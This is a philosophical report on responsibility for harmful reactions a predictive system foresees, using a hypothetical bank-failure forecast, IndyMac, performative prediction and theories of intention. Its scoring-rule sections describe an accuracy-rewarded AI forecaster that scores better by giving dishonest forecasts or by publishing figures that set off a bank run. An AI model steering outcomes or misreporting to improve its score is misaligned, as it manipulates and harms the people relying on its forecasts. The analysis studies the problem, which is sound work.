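# Responsibility for reactions that a predictive system foresees but does not intend

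## The question, an example and the kinds of responsibility

Unlike the weather, people can react to predictions about them, and their reactions can change what happens. A forecast that shops will run out of flour, for example, can lead people to buy all of it. Sometimes the reaction is harmful, and the forecaster expected it without wanting it. How responsible the forecaster is for that harm is a question in moral philosophy, part of older debates about responsibility for consequences and about the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. In this report, "predictive system" means any forecaster, whether a person, an institution or a machine.

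Bank failures have been the standard example of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" since the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the idea in 1948. Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, an article about scientists whose theories change the things they describe, begins with an economist who makes a bank run more likely by announcing that one is likely. Ortmann asks whether the economist should have kept quiet or had a duty to warn.

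### The bank forecast

Suppose a service publishes, every morning, the probability that a certain bank will fail within the month. Some depositors read it and withdraw their money. A bank lends out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once, so if enough people ask for their money, the bank fails, even if it would otherwise have survived the month. Depositors who withdraw early get their money back, but those who try later may not.

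Version A of the service bases its figure on the bank's bad loans, capital and sources of funding, and does not take readers into account. The books support a figure of, say, ten percent, and the service publishes it. The number frightens people, and the bank fails.

The makers of version B have noticed that figures like A's keep coming out too low, because publishing a figure of ten percent causes withdrawals, and withdrawals cause failures. Version B therefore includes its readers in the model and looks for a number that will still be right after they have reacted to it (economists call this a fixed point). Suppose that number is forty percent. The service predicts that many depositors will run if it publishes, publishes anyway, and they run. Its goal was an accurate forecast, and it did not aim to make anyone withdraw.

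Version C starts with a desired reaction and picks the output that will produce it. It publishes forty percent to start a run if its owner has bet on the bank's shares falling, or two percent if its owner wants everyone to stay calm. Whether the motive is greedy or public-spirited, it uses the number to influence readers.

Ortmann finds the same attitudes among scientists. Some ignore the effect of their predictions ("ex-ante ignorance"), some build it into the model ("endogenisation"), and some use it ("manipulation", which for Ortmann need not involve deceit). The reaction need not be harmful. In Ortmann's main case, many COVID-19 models overestimated infections, partly because people who heard the predictions became more careful.

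Something close to the bank forecast happened in California in 2008. On June 26 Senator Charles Schumer wrote to two federal regulators expressing doubts about the viability of IndyMac, a $32 billion bank in Pasadena, and the letter became public. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and on July 11 the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), closed it. In its press release, *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), the OTS called the run that followed the letter the "immediate cause" of the closing. The OTS also said that the bank was already in distress. It had judged IndyMac to be in "troubled condition" after an examination that began in January.

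The regulator's director, John Reich, compared IndyMac to a cancer patient on chemotherapy who dies of a heart attack instead, and said that Schumer had brought on the heart attack. Schumer replied that the trouble came from years of bad practices, which the regulator should have stopped. Both remarks appear in American Banker's *IndyMac Fails*. The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac's Failure* reports that he also said everything in the letter was already public. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because a depositor who knew every fact in the letter could still learn from its release that many other depositors were now reading those facts, which is what matters in a run. Neither man's remarks show whether Schumer expected a run, and without knowing that, nobody can say whether his letter was more like version A or version B.

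### Why version B is the hard one

To cause a run is to contribute to it, whatever one knew at the time. To foresee it is to expect it as a result of one's actions. To intend it is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, though theories of intention disagree about exactly what counts as intended. In the example, every version causes a run except a version C that aims at calm and succeeds in producing it. Version A does not foresee the run, although the run may well have been foreseeable, meaning that a careful forecaster in that position would have expected it. Version B foresees it. Version C both foresees and intends it when its owner has bet against the bank.

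Most people have a ready response to versions A and C. Version A did not foresee the run, so the question is whether it should have. Version C published in order to cause the run, so it is hard to deny that it is responsible. Version B foresees the run as C does but does not aim to cause it. It may publish the same forty percent on the same morning to the same readers, expecting the same reaction. An outside observer could not tell B from C, and the depositors who arrive too late are equally badly off in both cases.

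In B's defence, it foresaw the run because it did its job well, and a less careful service would have missed it. It would be odd if a service lost its excuse by taking care. But once B foresees the run, it has choices that A did not know it was making. It could publish nothing, warn the bank's regulator in private, or print ten percent knowing that ten percent would be wrong.

Ortmann rejects the idea that modelling the reaction relieves the scientist of responsibility. Following the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, Ortmann argues that a modeller who chooses the accurate model also chooses the outcome that comes with it, so the choice still needs defending. Khosrowi and Ortmann are concerned with scientists making political decisions that belong to others, rather than with blame. Their argument applies to blame only in showing that version B was not simply reporting an existing fact, because nothing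 made the bank's chance of failure forty percent before the forecast was published.

An institution can also choose an outcome by withholding information. In February 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, announced that it would stop disclosing the total assets of the banks on its "problem bank" list, as it had done since 1990. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, said that a large jump in the total could spur a run, since the growth of the biggest firms had made it easier to spot when one of them joined the list, as The Edge Malaysia reported in *US bank profits climb as regulator adjusts 'problem bank' tracking* (2025). The agency continued to publish the number of problem banks, which the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2024* puts at 66. The FDIC foresaw how readers would react and changed what it published to prevent that reaction, so it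 fits version C as defined above, although it acted openly and for a purpose that few depositors would object to.

### What "responsible" can mean

Reich's remark about a heart attack was a claim about what caused the failure. Schumer replied that the regulator had not done its job, which is a claim about who deserves blame. Both claims can be true, because the word "responsible" covers several relations between an agent and an outcome.

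Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it does not follow that they deserve blame. In the bank example, the service is causally responsible if its figure helped bring the depositors to the counter.

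*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) defines an agent as blameworthy if blame would be appropriate, whether or not anyone blames the agent. The service is blameworthy if a depositor who lost her savings would be right to resent it for publishing.

Answerability requires less. Van de Poel and Sand imagine that you are talking to someone and suddenly slap her. She may demand to know why, and you owe her an answer, even if it is that you have a condition that causes seizures. To ask, she needs only a reasonable suspicion that you were in control of your arm. Van de Poel and Sand call this accountability, but other philosophers, including Gary Watson, use that word for being open to blame, so "answerability" is clearer here. In the example, the depositor may ask the service why it published, and it owes her an explanation even if the explanation clears it.

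Liability is the obligation to put things right, by payment or repair. Some philosophers hold that only the blameworthy can be morally liable, while others think that having caused the harm is sometimes enough. The person with the seizures ought at least to call a doctor after recovering. The service is liable if it has to pay towards the depositors' losses, and a law could require that payment without a finding of fault.

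Responsibility can also be forward-looking, meaning a duty about events that have not happened yet, as when people say that a bank supervisor has a responsibility to prevent runs. Neglecting such a duty is one way to become blameworthy.

### Control and awareness

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The agent must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have been aware, in some suitable sense, of what she was doing and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses the second condition at length. According to a principle of Carolina Sartorio's, an agent who is responsible for something is also responsible for what it causes, provided the awareness condition holds. In the bank example, publishing is the cause and the run is the outcome.

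Control over publishing is easy to establish. On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account, an agent has control over an act if it came from a process of her own that responds to reasons, even if she could not have done otherwise. An analyst who would have withheld the forecast if she had learned of an error in the data has that kind of control in every version of the example. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023), which builds formal definitions of responsibility, adopts an undemanding substitute for machines, on which a system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program.

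Control over the run is more complicated, because a run can start in many ways. For such outcomes, Fischer and Ravizza hold that the agent has control only if the result would have been different had the agent acted differently and no other trigger occurred. The service meets this condition if the bank would have lasted the month without the forecast, but probably not if the run was already under way.

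Van de Poel and Sand report a case that is a problem for the test. Three people, each unaware of the others, pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the amounts would poison it. The lake would have been poisoned even if any one of them had held back, yet it seems wrong to say that none of them is responsible. Similarly, if three forecasting services each raised an alarm, and any two alarms were enough to start a run, each service could say that the run would have happened without it. Van de Poel and Sand suggest asking only whether there is some scenario in which the agent's act makes the difference, and they concede that this may be too weak. Whatever its result, the test does not distinguish an A from a B that publishes the same figure about the same bank, because the result depends on the state of the bank and on who else is publishing. In every version, the forecast leads to a run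 only through the depositors' own decisions.

In the Encyclopedia's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives.

Version A is like John if he mistakes the button for a light switch. His ignorance seems to excuse him unless it is itself his fault, perhaps because he threw the manual away unread or overlooked a warning sign above the button. The history of bank runs is a fairly clear warning to anyone who publishes forecasts about banks. Many philosophers ask whether the agent could reasonably have foreseen the result, and by that standard A may have no excuse. Michael Zimmerman and others hold the stricter view that ignorance is blameworthy only if it goes back to some earlier act that the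 agent knew to be wrong. On this view, a forecaster is to blame for her ignorance if she refused to study her readers for fear of what she would find, knowing that she ought to look, but not if the thought of studying them never occurred to her.

Version B knows what it is doing, expects the run and knows that it could have stayed silent, but this awareness may not be enough for responsibility. First, it may not be specific enough. B expects withdrawals in the aggregate but cannot predict which depositors will lose their savings, and its model may represent only money leaving accounts, not fear. Some philosophers require a belief that exactly this kind of event could result, while others require only a belief that someone would or might be harmed. Second, the people behind B may sincerely think that publishing is right because readers deserve honest numbers. They are then not to blame if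 blame requires believing that one is doing wrong, but if the act is in fact wrong, they can be blamed on the view that it is enough to know the facts that make it wrong, such as that people will lose their savings.

A version C that wants the run is aware of everything B is aware of. Neither the control condition nor the awareness condition involves intention, so on those conditions alone B and C are almost equally responsible. Anyone who thinks C is worse has to base that judgment on C's aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman denies that consequences, even foreseen ones, add anything to the blame for a wrong decision. On his view, B should be judged on its decision to publish, and the run that follows doesn't make that decision more blameworthy.

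### Who might be responsible

So far, "the service" has meant a single agent. That fits an analyst with a spreadsheet and a newsletter, but when a program makes the forecast, there are at least the system that computes the number, the developer who decided whether its model should include the readers, and the publisher who released the result. They may not all know the same things. For example, the developer can know that the model predicts a run, while the publisher, working to a deadline, sees only a percentage.

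Philosophers distinguish between excusing an agent and exempting one. An excused agent is fit for blame in general but not for this act, while an exempt agent, such as a very young child, is not fit for blame at all. If a predictive system is exempt, any blame must fall on the people involved with it or on nobody.

The readers who withdrew their money are also candidates for responsibility, but no single withdrawal brings the bank down. Christopher Kutz discusses a similar problem in the bombing of Dresden. The Allies sent far more bombers than they needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could say that his own part made no difference. Kutz bases the pilots' responsibility on the overlapping intentions with which they took part, rather than on their individual contributions. Depositors in a run share no such intention. Each wants her own money back and would much prefer that the others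 left theirs in the bank.

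## How a published prediction brings about the reaction it predicts

Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His example is an imaginary bank that is doing well until a rumour spreads, one Wednesday in 1932, that it is insolvent. Two dozen factory workers queue to withdraw their savings, more depositors join them, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton thought such prophecies were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true.

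Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, describes a bank run as a chain of reactions. The first depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. The second takes her withdrawal as a sign of trouble and withdraws his, which gives the third two reasons to worry. Biggs counts this as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the outcome depends on the belief, so that the bank would have survived if its depositors had thought it sound. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process, as depositors do when they think they are reacting to the bank's failure but are actually causing it.

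Merton's definition suits a rumour better than a probability, because one bank's failure does not make "forty percent" true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, offers a definition that covers both. A prediction is strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch the outcome, and weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome's probability. Even a weakly reflexive prediction can change the probability greatly. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin, so Jones has less than one chance in a thousand of winning. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, which leaves Smith with less than one chance in a thousand. The bank forecast is weakly reflexive in the same way.

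### Whether a public forecast can be correct

A published prediction can be correct even when people's reactions to it change the outcome. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it for election forecasts in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954).

If the published chance that the bank will fail is p, the actual chance once depositors have read p is f(p). Version B looks for a fixed point, which is any p for which f(p) = p.

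The bank forecast as first described fits the formula f(p) = 0.10 + 0.75p, where p is the published chance of failure and f(p) is the chance after depositors react. Based on the bank's books alone, the chance is 10 percent, and each percentage point in the published forecast frightens enough depositors to add 0.75 points. Version A publishes 0.10, which raises the chance to 0.175. If A published 0.175 the next day, the chance would rise to about 0.23. The gap between the published and resulting chances shrinks with each correction and closes at 0.40, the figure that version B publishes, because 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.40.

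When there are only two outcomes, a graph is enough to prove that a fixed point exists. The graph shows f(p) as a curve from p = 0 to p = 1, along with the diagonal on which f(p) equals p. A probability cannot be less than 0 or more than 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to any number of outcomes.

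If readers' reactions jump at some published figure, there may be no correct figure to publish. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is at least fifty percent, and a rescue lowers the actual chance from ninety percent to ten. Any published figure below fifty percent is then too low, and any figure of fifty percent or more is too high. Where reactions are smooth, a forecaster cannot claim that every public figure would have been wrong. But the proofs show only that a correct figure exists. To find one, the forecaster needs to know how readers will react, and there may be several correct figures with very different consequences.

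### Calm and panic

Real depositors are unlikely to react as evenly as the formula assumes. Suppose instead that they ignore low figures and panic at high ones. If the service publishes anything up to 0.3, the chance of failure is 0.05. As the published figure increases from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance rises in a straight line to 0.95, and it stays there for higher figures. This bank has three fixed points, at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

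The middle one is unstable. If the service publishes 0.52 instead of 0.5, the chance of failure becomes 0.545. If it publishes 0.545 the next day, the chance becomes about 0.60, and two more corrections take it to 0.95. The same procedure starting from 0.48 leads down to 0.05. So a service that keeps correcting its figure this way ends at calm or panic, depending on which side of 0.5 it started.

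Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) how the same bank can either stay calm or suffer a panic. The following example simplifies their model and uses invented numbers. A hundred people deposit $100 each, and the bank promises $110 to anyone who withdraws early. Its investments are worth $10,000 if it sells them early and grow by half if it holds them. Twenty depositors need cash early. If only those twenty withdraw, the bank pays out $2,200, the remaining $7,800 grows to $11,700, and the other eighty get about $146 each. Those eighty do better by waiting, provided they expect each other to wait. But if all hundred come at once, the money runs out at the ninety-first customer. Anyone who had waited would get nothing, so a depositor who expects a run does better by joining it.

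Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no depositor could do better by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. The bank's investments are the same in both, but depositors expect different things of each other. Diamond and Dybvig noted that anything everyone can see might change those expectations, including a negative government forecast. Deposit insurance removes the panic in their model, because an insured depositor has no reason to run even if everyone else does. At a bank without it, depositors can use a published probability to guess what the others will do.

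The service cannot use accuracy to decide which of the two to publish. A common measure of accuracy is squared error, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0. The expected squared error for the bank with three fixed points is shown below.

| Published figure | Chance of failure once published | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
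| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.1100 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.1100 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

At a fixed point, the expected error is p(1 − p), which is the same for p = 0.05 and p = 0.95. A service that aimed only for accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its collapse.

The tie is also fragile. Suppose the bank is slightly weaker, so that its chance of failure in calm conditions is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The calm forecast now has an expected error of 0.09, while the panic forecast still has 0.0475. A system whose only reward is accuracy does better by publishing 0.95 and setting off the run, though nobody gave it a reason to want one. (Whether a system that picks the panic for this reason intends it is a separate question.)

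### What a reward for accuracy encourages

Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, reward honest forecasts from people or machines. Under these rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. This is guaranteed only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when it does.

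The expected squared error of a public forecast splits into two parts:

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

A forecaster's expected penalty for error has two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true chance of the event, and the other is the gap between the published figure and that true chance. An ordinary forecaster can affect only the gap, and honesty reduces it to zero. A forecaster whose prediction influences the event can also reduce the uncertainty by making the event more certain one way or the other, and may get a lower total penalty by being somewhat dishonest.

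If the service announces the honest figure of 0.40 for Version B's bank, its expected error is 0.24. If it instead announces that the bank cannot fail, depositors stay calm, the true chance of failure is 0.10, and the expected error is also 0.10. The false reassurance therefore scores much better than the honest figure. A forecast that causes panic can also score well. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the best-scoring announcement is that a run is certain, after which its true chance is about 95 percent.

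Such cases are not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one, even if the forecast has only a mild influence. They also prove that, for a reaction function f drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly zero or one. The bank with three fixed points is an exception because its reaction function is flat at both ends, so a small change to the forecast there does not change the reaction.

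How far this can be fixed depends on the number of outcomes. With two outcomes, such as failure and survival, and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes. These rules are hard to use because the stakes must vary enormously from one probability to another. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three outcomes (say, the bank survives, fails or merges with a rival), no proper scoring rule can do this, and a forecaster can still score better by being somewhat dishonest. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reaction functions, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulation was a toy model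 with simple linear reactions, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem would be for a real forecaster.

A scoring rule that ensures honesty still gives the forecaster a reason to prefer some honest forecasts over others. When there are two outcomes and several fixed points, the best-scoring fixed point is always either the lowest or the highest. Which one scores best depends on the scoring rule, not on depositors' interests.

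Another approach is to stop the system from taking its own influence into account. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, whose *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the subject to machine learning, distinguish two goals for a model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error once its own effects are counted. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own release produces, treating those data as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A developer can reach one by repeatedly retraining the model on the latest results, if the reaction to each new forecast is not too strong. This is the day-by-day correction already described for the bank.

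Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, in their 2025 survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, draw a related distinction between learning, where a model reduces its error by finding patterns in people's behaviour, and steering, where it does so by pushing that behaviour towards something easier to predict. The retraining just described removes the reward for steering. It does not prevent a panic, because a bank service that happens to start at 0.6 will still correct its prediction up to 0.95. The developers could then truthfully say that nothing in the system favoured a run, but they could have found out in advance that it was heading towards one.

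### Mistakes that leave no trace

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are dangerous because they can hide a forecaster's mistake. The mistake, which they call a process mistake, is to treat something as beyond one's influence when one's own use of the prediction affects it. Version A makes this mistake about depositors. Forecasters usually discover it because the unnoticed influence makes their predictions come out wrong. But if the influence happens to push events towards the prediction, the prediction comes true and the mistake goes unnoticed.

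In one illustration, police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, where officers record more crime simply because more of them are there to see it. At the end of the month the forecasts look good, so the captain goes on trusting them. A second captain uses the forecasts only to share out difficult shifts and doesn't change the number of patrols. She sees that the forecasts are useless and starts looking for the fault. A third captain keeps officers away from the predicted places, so they record less crime there, and she too learns that something is wrong.

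The same thing can happen with perfectly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a service publishes 0.95 for a hundred separate banks like the one with three fixed points. About 95 of them fail, so the service has an excellent record. If it had published 0.05 for all of them, about five would have failed, and its record would have been just as good. The choice of figure caused about ninety failures, but comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal this. Merton warned in 1948 that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along.

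Kopec shows that when a prediction is strongly self-fulfilling, its coming true is no evidence for the theory behind it. An observation supports a theory if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If announcing a collapse is enough to cause it, the collapse will happen whether or not the theory is true. If the announcement has a weaker effect, the collapse can be weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, stronger evidence, or even evidence against it, depending on whom the announcement influences.

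A good track record is therefore a poor defence for version A. King and Mertens accept that a careful person could have anticipated the effect of extra patrols without waiting for an error, and the same is true of a forecast about a bank. They think the case is different when a system is so complex that the best available test is to check its predictions against outcomes. People can then run that test conscientiously and still miss the harm, which makes it more plausible that their ignorance excuses them.

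Knowing that a forecast affects the outcome does not make it possible to learn from that outcome whether the forecast was good. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss coma patients who die after doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of the prediction. Like version B, the doctors know that their forecast will affect what happens. The paper points out that everyone involved may fully understand how the prediction leads to the death, and that nobody need intend a poor outcome as such. But if the prediction was wrong and the patient would have recovered, the death conceals the mistake.

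### Medical models that harm patients and stay accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) formalise the problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their leading hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with good predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

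The new policy can make the model look more accurate while causing more deaths. In an invented example, a hundred patients have slow-growing tumours and a hundred have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, only the first group gets treatment; 60 of them still survive, but only 20 of the second group do. Doctors often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the twenty additional deaths widen the difference in survival between the two groups.

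The formal result covers a simple setting, with one treatment, one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and a past policy that treated everyone or no one. The new policy treats one group and not the other, and the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose the model predicts survival, the hospital treats the group with the better prediction, and the treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC will then stay the same or rise once the hospital uses the model. If the hospital used to treat everyone, and the group that loses the treatment was benefiting from it, using the model also harms that group. Both conclusions hold regardless of how accurate the model was on past records.

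If the hospital had previously treated nobody, a rising AUC would be good news, because it would mean that the patients with good prospects were now doing even better. A falling AUC can also be good news, when treatment helps the patients who were doing worst and so narrows the gap between the groups. An institution that watches only the AUC could therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a helpful one.

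AUC measures only ranking, but a calibration check, which compares the model's predicted percentages with what happens, would catch the harm in the example. The model predicted that 40 percent of the second group would survive, and only 20 percent did, so it is no longer calibrated. But calibration is not a reliable sign of a good model either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a calibrated model that changes patients' outcomes loses its calibration once the hospital starts using it. If the model stays calibrated, either it left treatment unchanged or it changed treatment only where treatment had no effect.

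Retraining can then hide the harm again. If the hospital fits the model to its new records, the prediction for the second group falls to 20 percent, which is correct under the new policy. The hospital goes on withholding treatment, and the updated predictions keep coming true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital uses a model to rule out patients whose predicted chance of survival is below ten percent, doctors can miss later improvements in the machine that might have saved those patients, because none of them receive it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves less to learn from.

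Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this kind of harm can occur, and their simulations produce it without extreme treatment effects, but they do not show how often it occurs in real hospitals. To find out whether a particular model helps, they recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen doctors access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. A bank forecast would be hard to test this way, because depositors who did not receive the figure could hear it from those who did, or see the queue.

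## Intending a reaction and foreseeing it

Versions B and C of the bank forecast may differ only in the aims of the people behind them, so telling them apart requires an account of what an intention is and how it shows in people's actions.

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957), which shaped most of the later debate, introduces the subject under three headings: expressing an intention for the future, acting intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. An analyst may intend to publish tomorrow, type the figure intentionally, and publish it with the intention of starting a run. B and C differ in the intention with which the analyst publishes.

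Jeremy Bentham had drawn a similar distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped to move the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person saw that it was likely but was not moved by that prospect. His example is William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded on a hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was obliquely intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly and "ultimately" intentional, because he wanted it for its own sake. If he shot the king in order to rob the body, the death was directly but only "mediately" intentional, because he wanted it as a means. Most philosophers now use "intend" only for Bentham's direct kind and say that people merely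 foresee the oblique kind.

Anscombe also contrasted expressing an intention with making a prediction. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* gives the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam", and points out that grammar cannot separate the two because the same sentence can express either. The student would support a prediction with evidence, such as how little she has studied, and an intention with a reason for wanting to fail, such as annoying her parents.

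In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, that if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list and the shopper corrects his basket. Version B is like the detective because it changes its figure to fit what depositors will do. Version C is like the shopper because it starts with what depositors should do and looks for a way to make them do it. The comparison is imperfect because B's figure affects what depositors do, while the detective's list doesn't affect what the shopper buys.

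### Two bombers and two forecasters

Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. In a passage reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he compares two bomber pilots who both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, kill the children and terrorize the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will also destroy the school next to it and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a great deal and decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the harm. According to Bratman, the common-sense view is that only Terror Bomber intends to kill the children.

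Bratman supported that view by describing what an intention does in a person's planning. First, it requires the person to find a way to carry it out, so Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, perhaps by finding out when the school is full, while Strategic Bomber does not. Second, it rules out conflicting plans. If a troop movement would make the enemy evacuate the school, Terror Bomber can't order it without ruining his plan, but Strategic Bomber can. Third, it guides effort. If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber changes his target and Strategic Bomber keeps his.

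In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story leaves out too much of what the pilots believe. If they agree about what each bombing would achieve, it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children, and he may be worse because that choice is unwarranted. An example with two forecasters can avoid some of this problem if they agree on the facts and each has an understandable reason for publishing.

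Suppose two analysts each publish a forty percent chance that the bank will fail, and that both mean well. Carla thinks the bank's managers are incompetent. She wants the forecast to frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which would force the regulator to close the bank. Bruno thinks savers deserve an accurate figure, and he expects it to frighten depositors just as much.

Carla has to work out how to frighten people enough, so she thinks about the headline and the hour of release. Bruno has to get the number right. Carla cannot also plan to print a note saying the bank has plenty of cash for ordinary withdrawals, because it would calm her readers. Bruno can, although he would have to recalculate his figure for calmer readers. If nobody has withdrawn anything by noon, Carla sends the forecast to a newspaper, while Bruno decides his model of the readers is wrong and lowers the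 next day's figure. Someone who read their emails for a week could probably tell which of them intended the withdrawals.

### Would the plan have failed?

A quicker test is whether the agent would consider the plan a failure if the effect did not happen. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, applies it to Barrett, who tried to free friends from jail by blowing a hole in the prison wall. The explosion killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett's plan would have been no less successful if nobody had died, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he was certain they would happen. Carla's plan, by contrast, fails if her forecast leaves everyone calm.

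Bruno's case is harder than Barrett's. His forty percent is correct only if depositors react, because without their fear the bank's chance of failure is ten percent. If everyone stayed calm, his forecast would be wrong and he might well call it a failure, so the check, taken literally, wrongly implies that he intends the fear. A weather forecaster who predicts rain also fails if the day stays dry, but she does not intend the rain. Duff's full account avoids this mistake because it also requires an intended effect to be part of the agent's reason for acting. Bruno did not publish in order to frighten anyone. If he had learned beforehand that readers would stay calm, he would have been content to publish ten percent, whereas Carla would have looked for something more alarming.

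Caring only about accuracy is not always a defence, though. For the slightly weaker of the panic-prone banks described earlier, a forecast of 0.95 sets off a panic and scores better than the calm forecast of 0.10. An analyst who picks 0.95 because the panic will improve her record is using the depositors' fear as a means, so she intends it as much as Carla does, although she has nothing against the bank. (Whether a machine could do the same depends on whether machines can have intentions.)

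Even if Bruno does not intend the run, it would be odd to say that he starts it unintentionally, as if by accident. Duff therefore separates intending an effect from bringing it about intentionally. Someone who crosses a snow-covered lawn knows that she will leave footprints, but people would not normally say that she marks the snow intentionally. They would if there was a reason to leave it unmarked. For Duff, people bring about a foreseen side effect intentionally when it counts as a reason against what they are doing, because others can ask them to justify it. A panic is such a reason, so Bruno frightens the depositors intentionally without intending to.

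Bruno might reply that a forecaster's only job is to be accurate. Duff considers an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. The examiner can argue that she does not end it intentionally, because careers are not an examiner's concern. Whether she is right depends on what examiners should take into account, and people disagree about that. Calling Bruno's act intentional likewise involves judging what forecasters owe their readers. Whether causing a harm one only foresees is any less wrong than causing an intended harm is a separate question.

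### The closeness problem

An agent can describe her aim so narrowly that a reaction she intended seems merely foreseen. Carla may say, "I wanted them to leave, not to be afraid." Philippa Foot raised this difficulty in 1967 with a story about cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they want only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death is a side effect. Foot thought the claim absurd but admitted that it is hard to say how close an effect must be to someone's aim to count as part of it.

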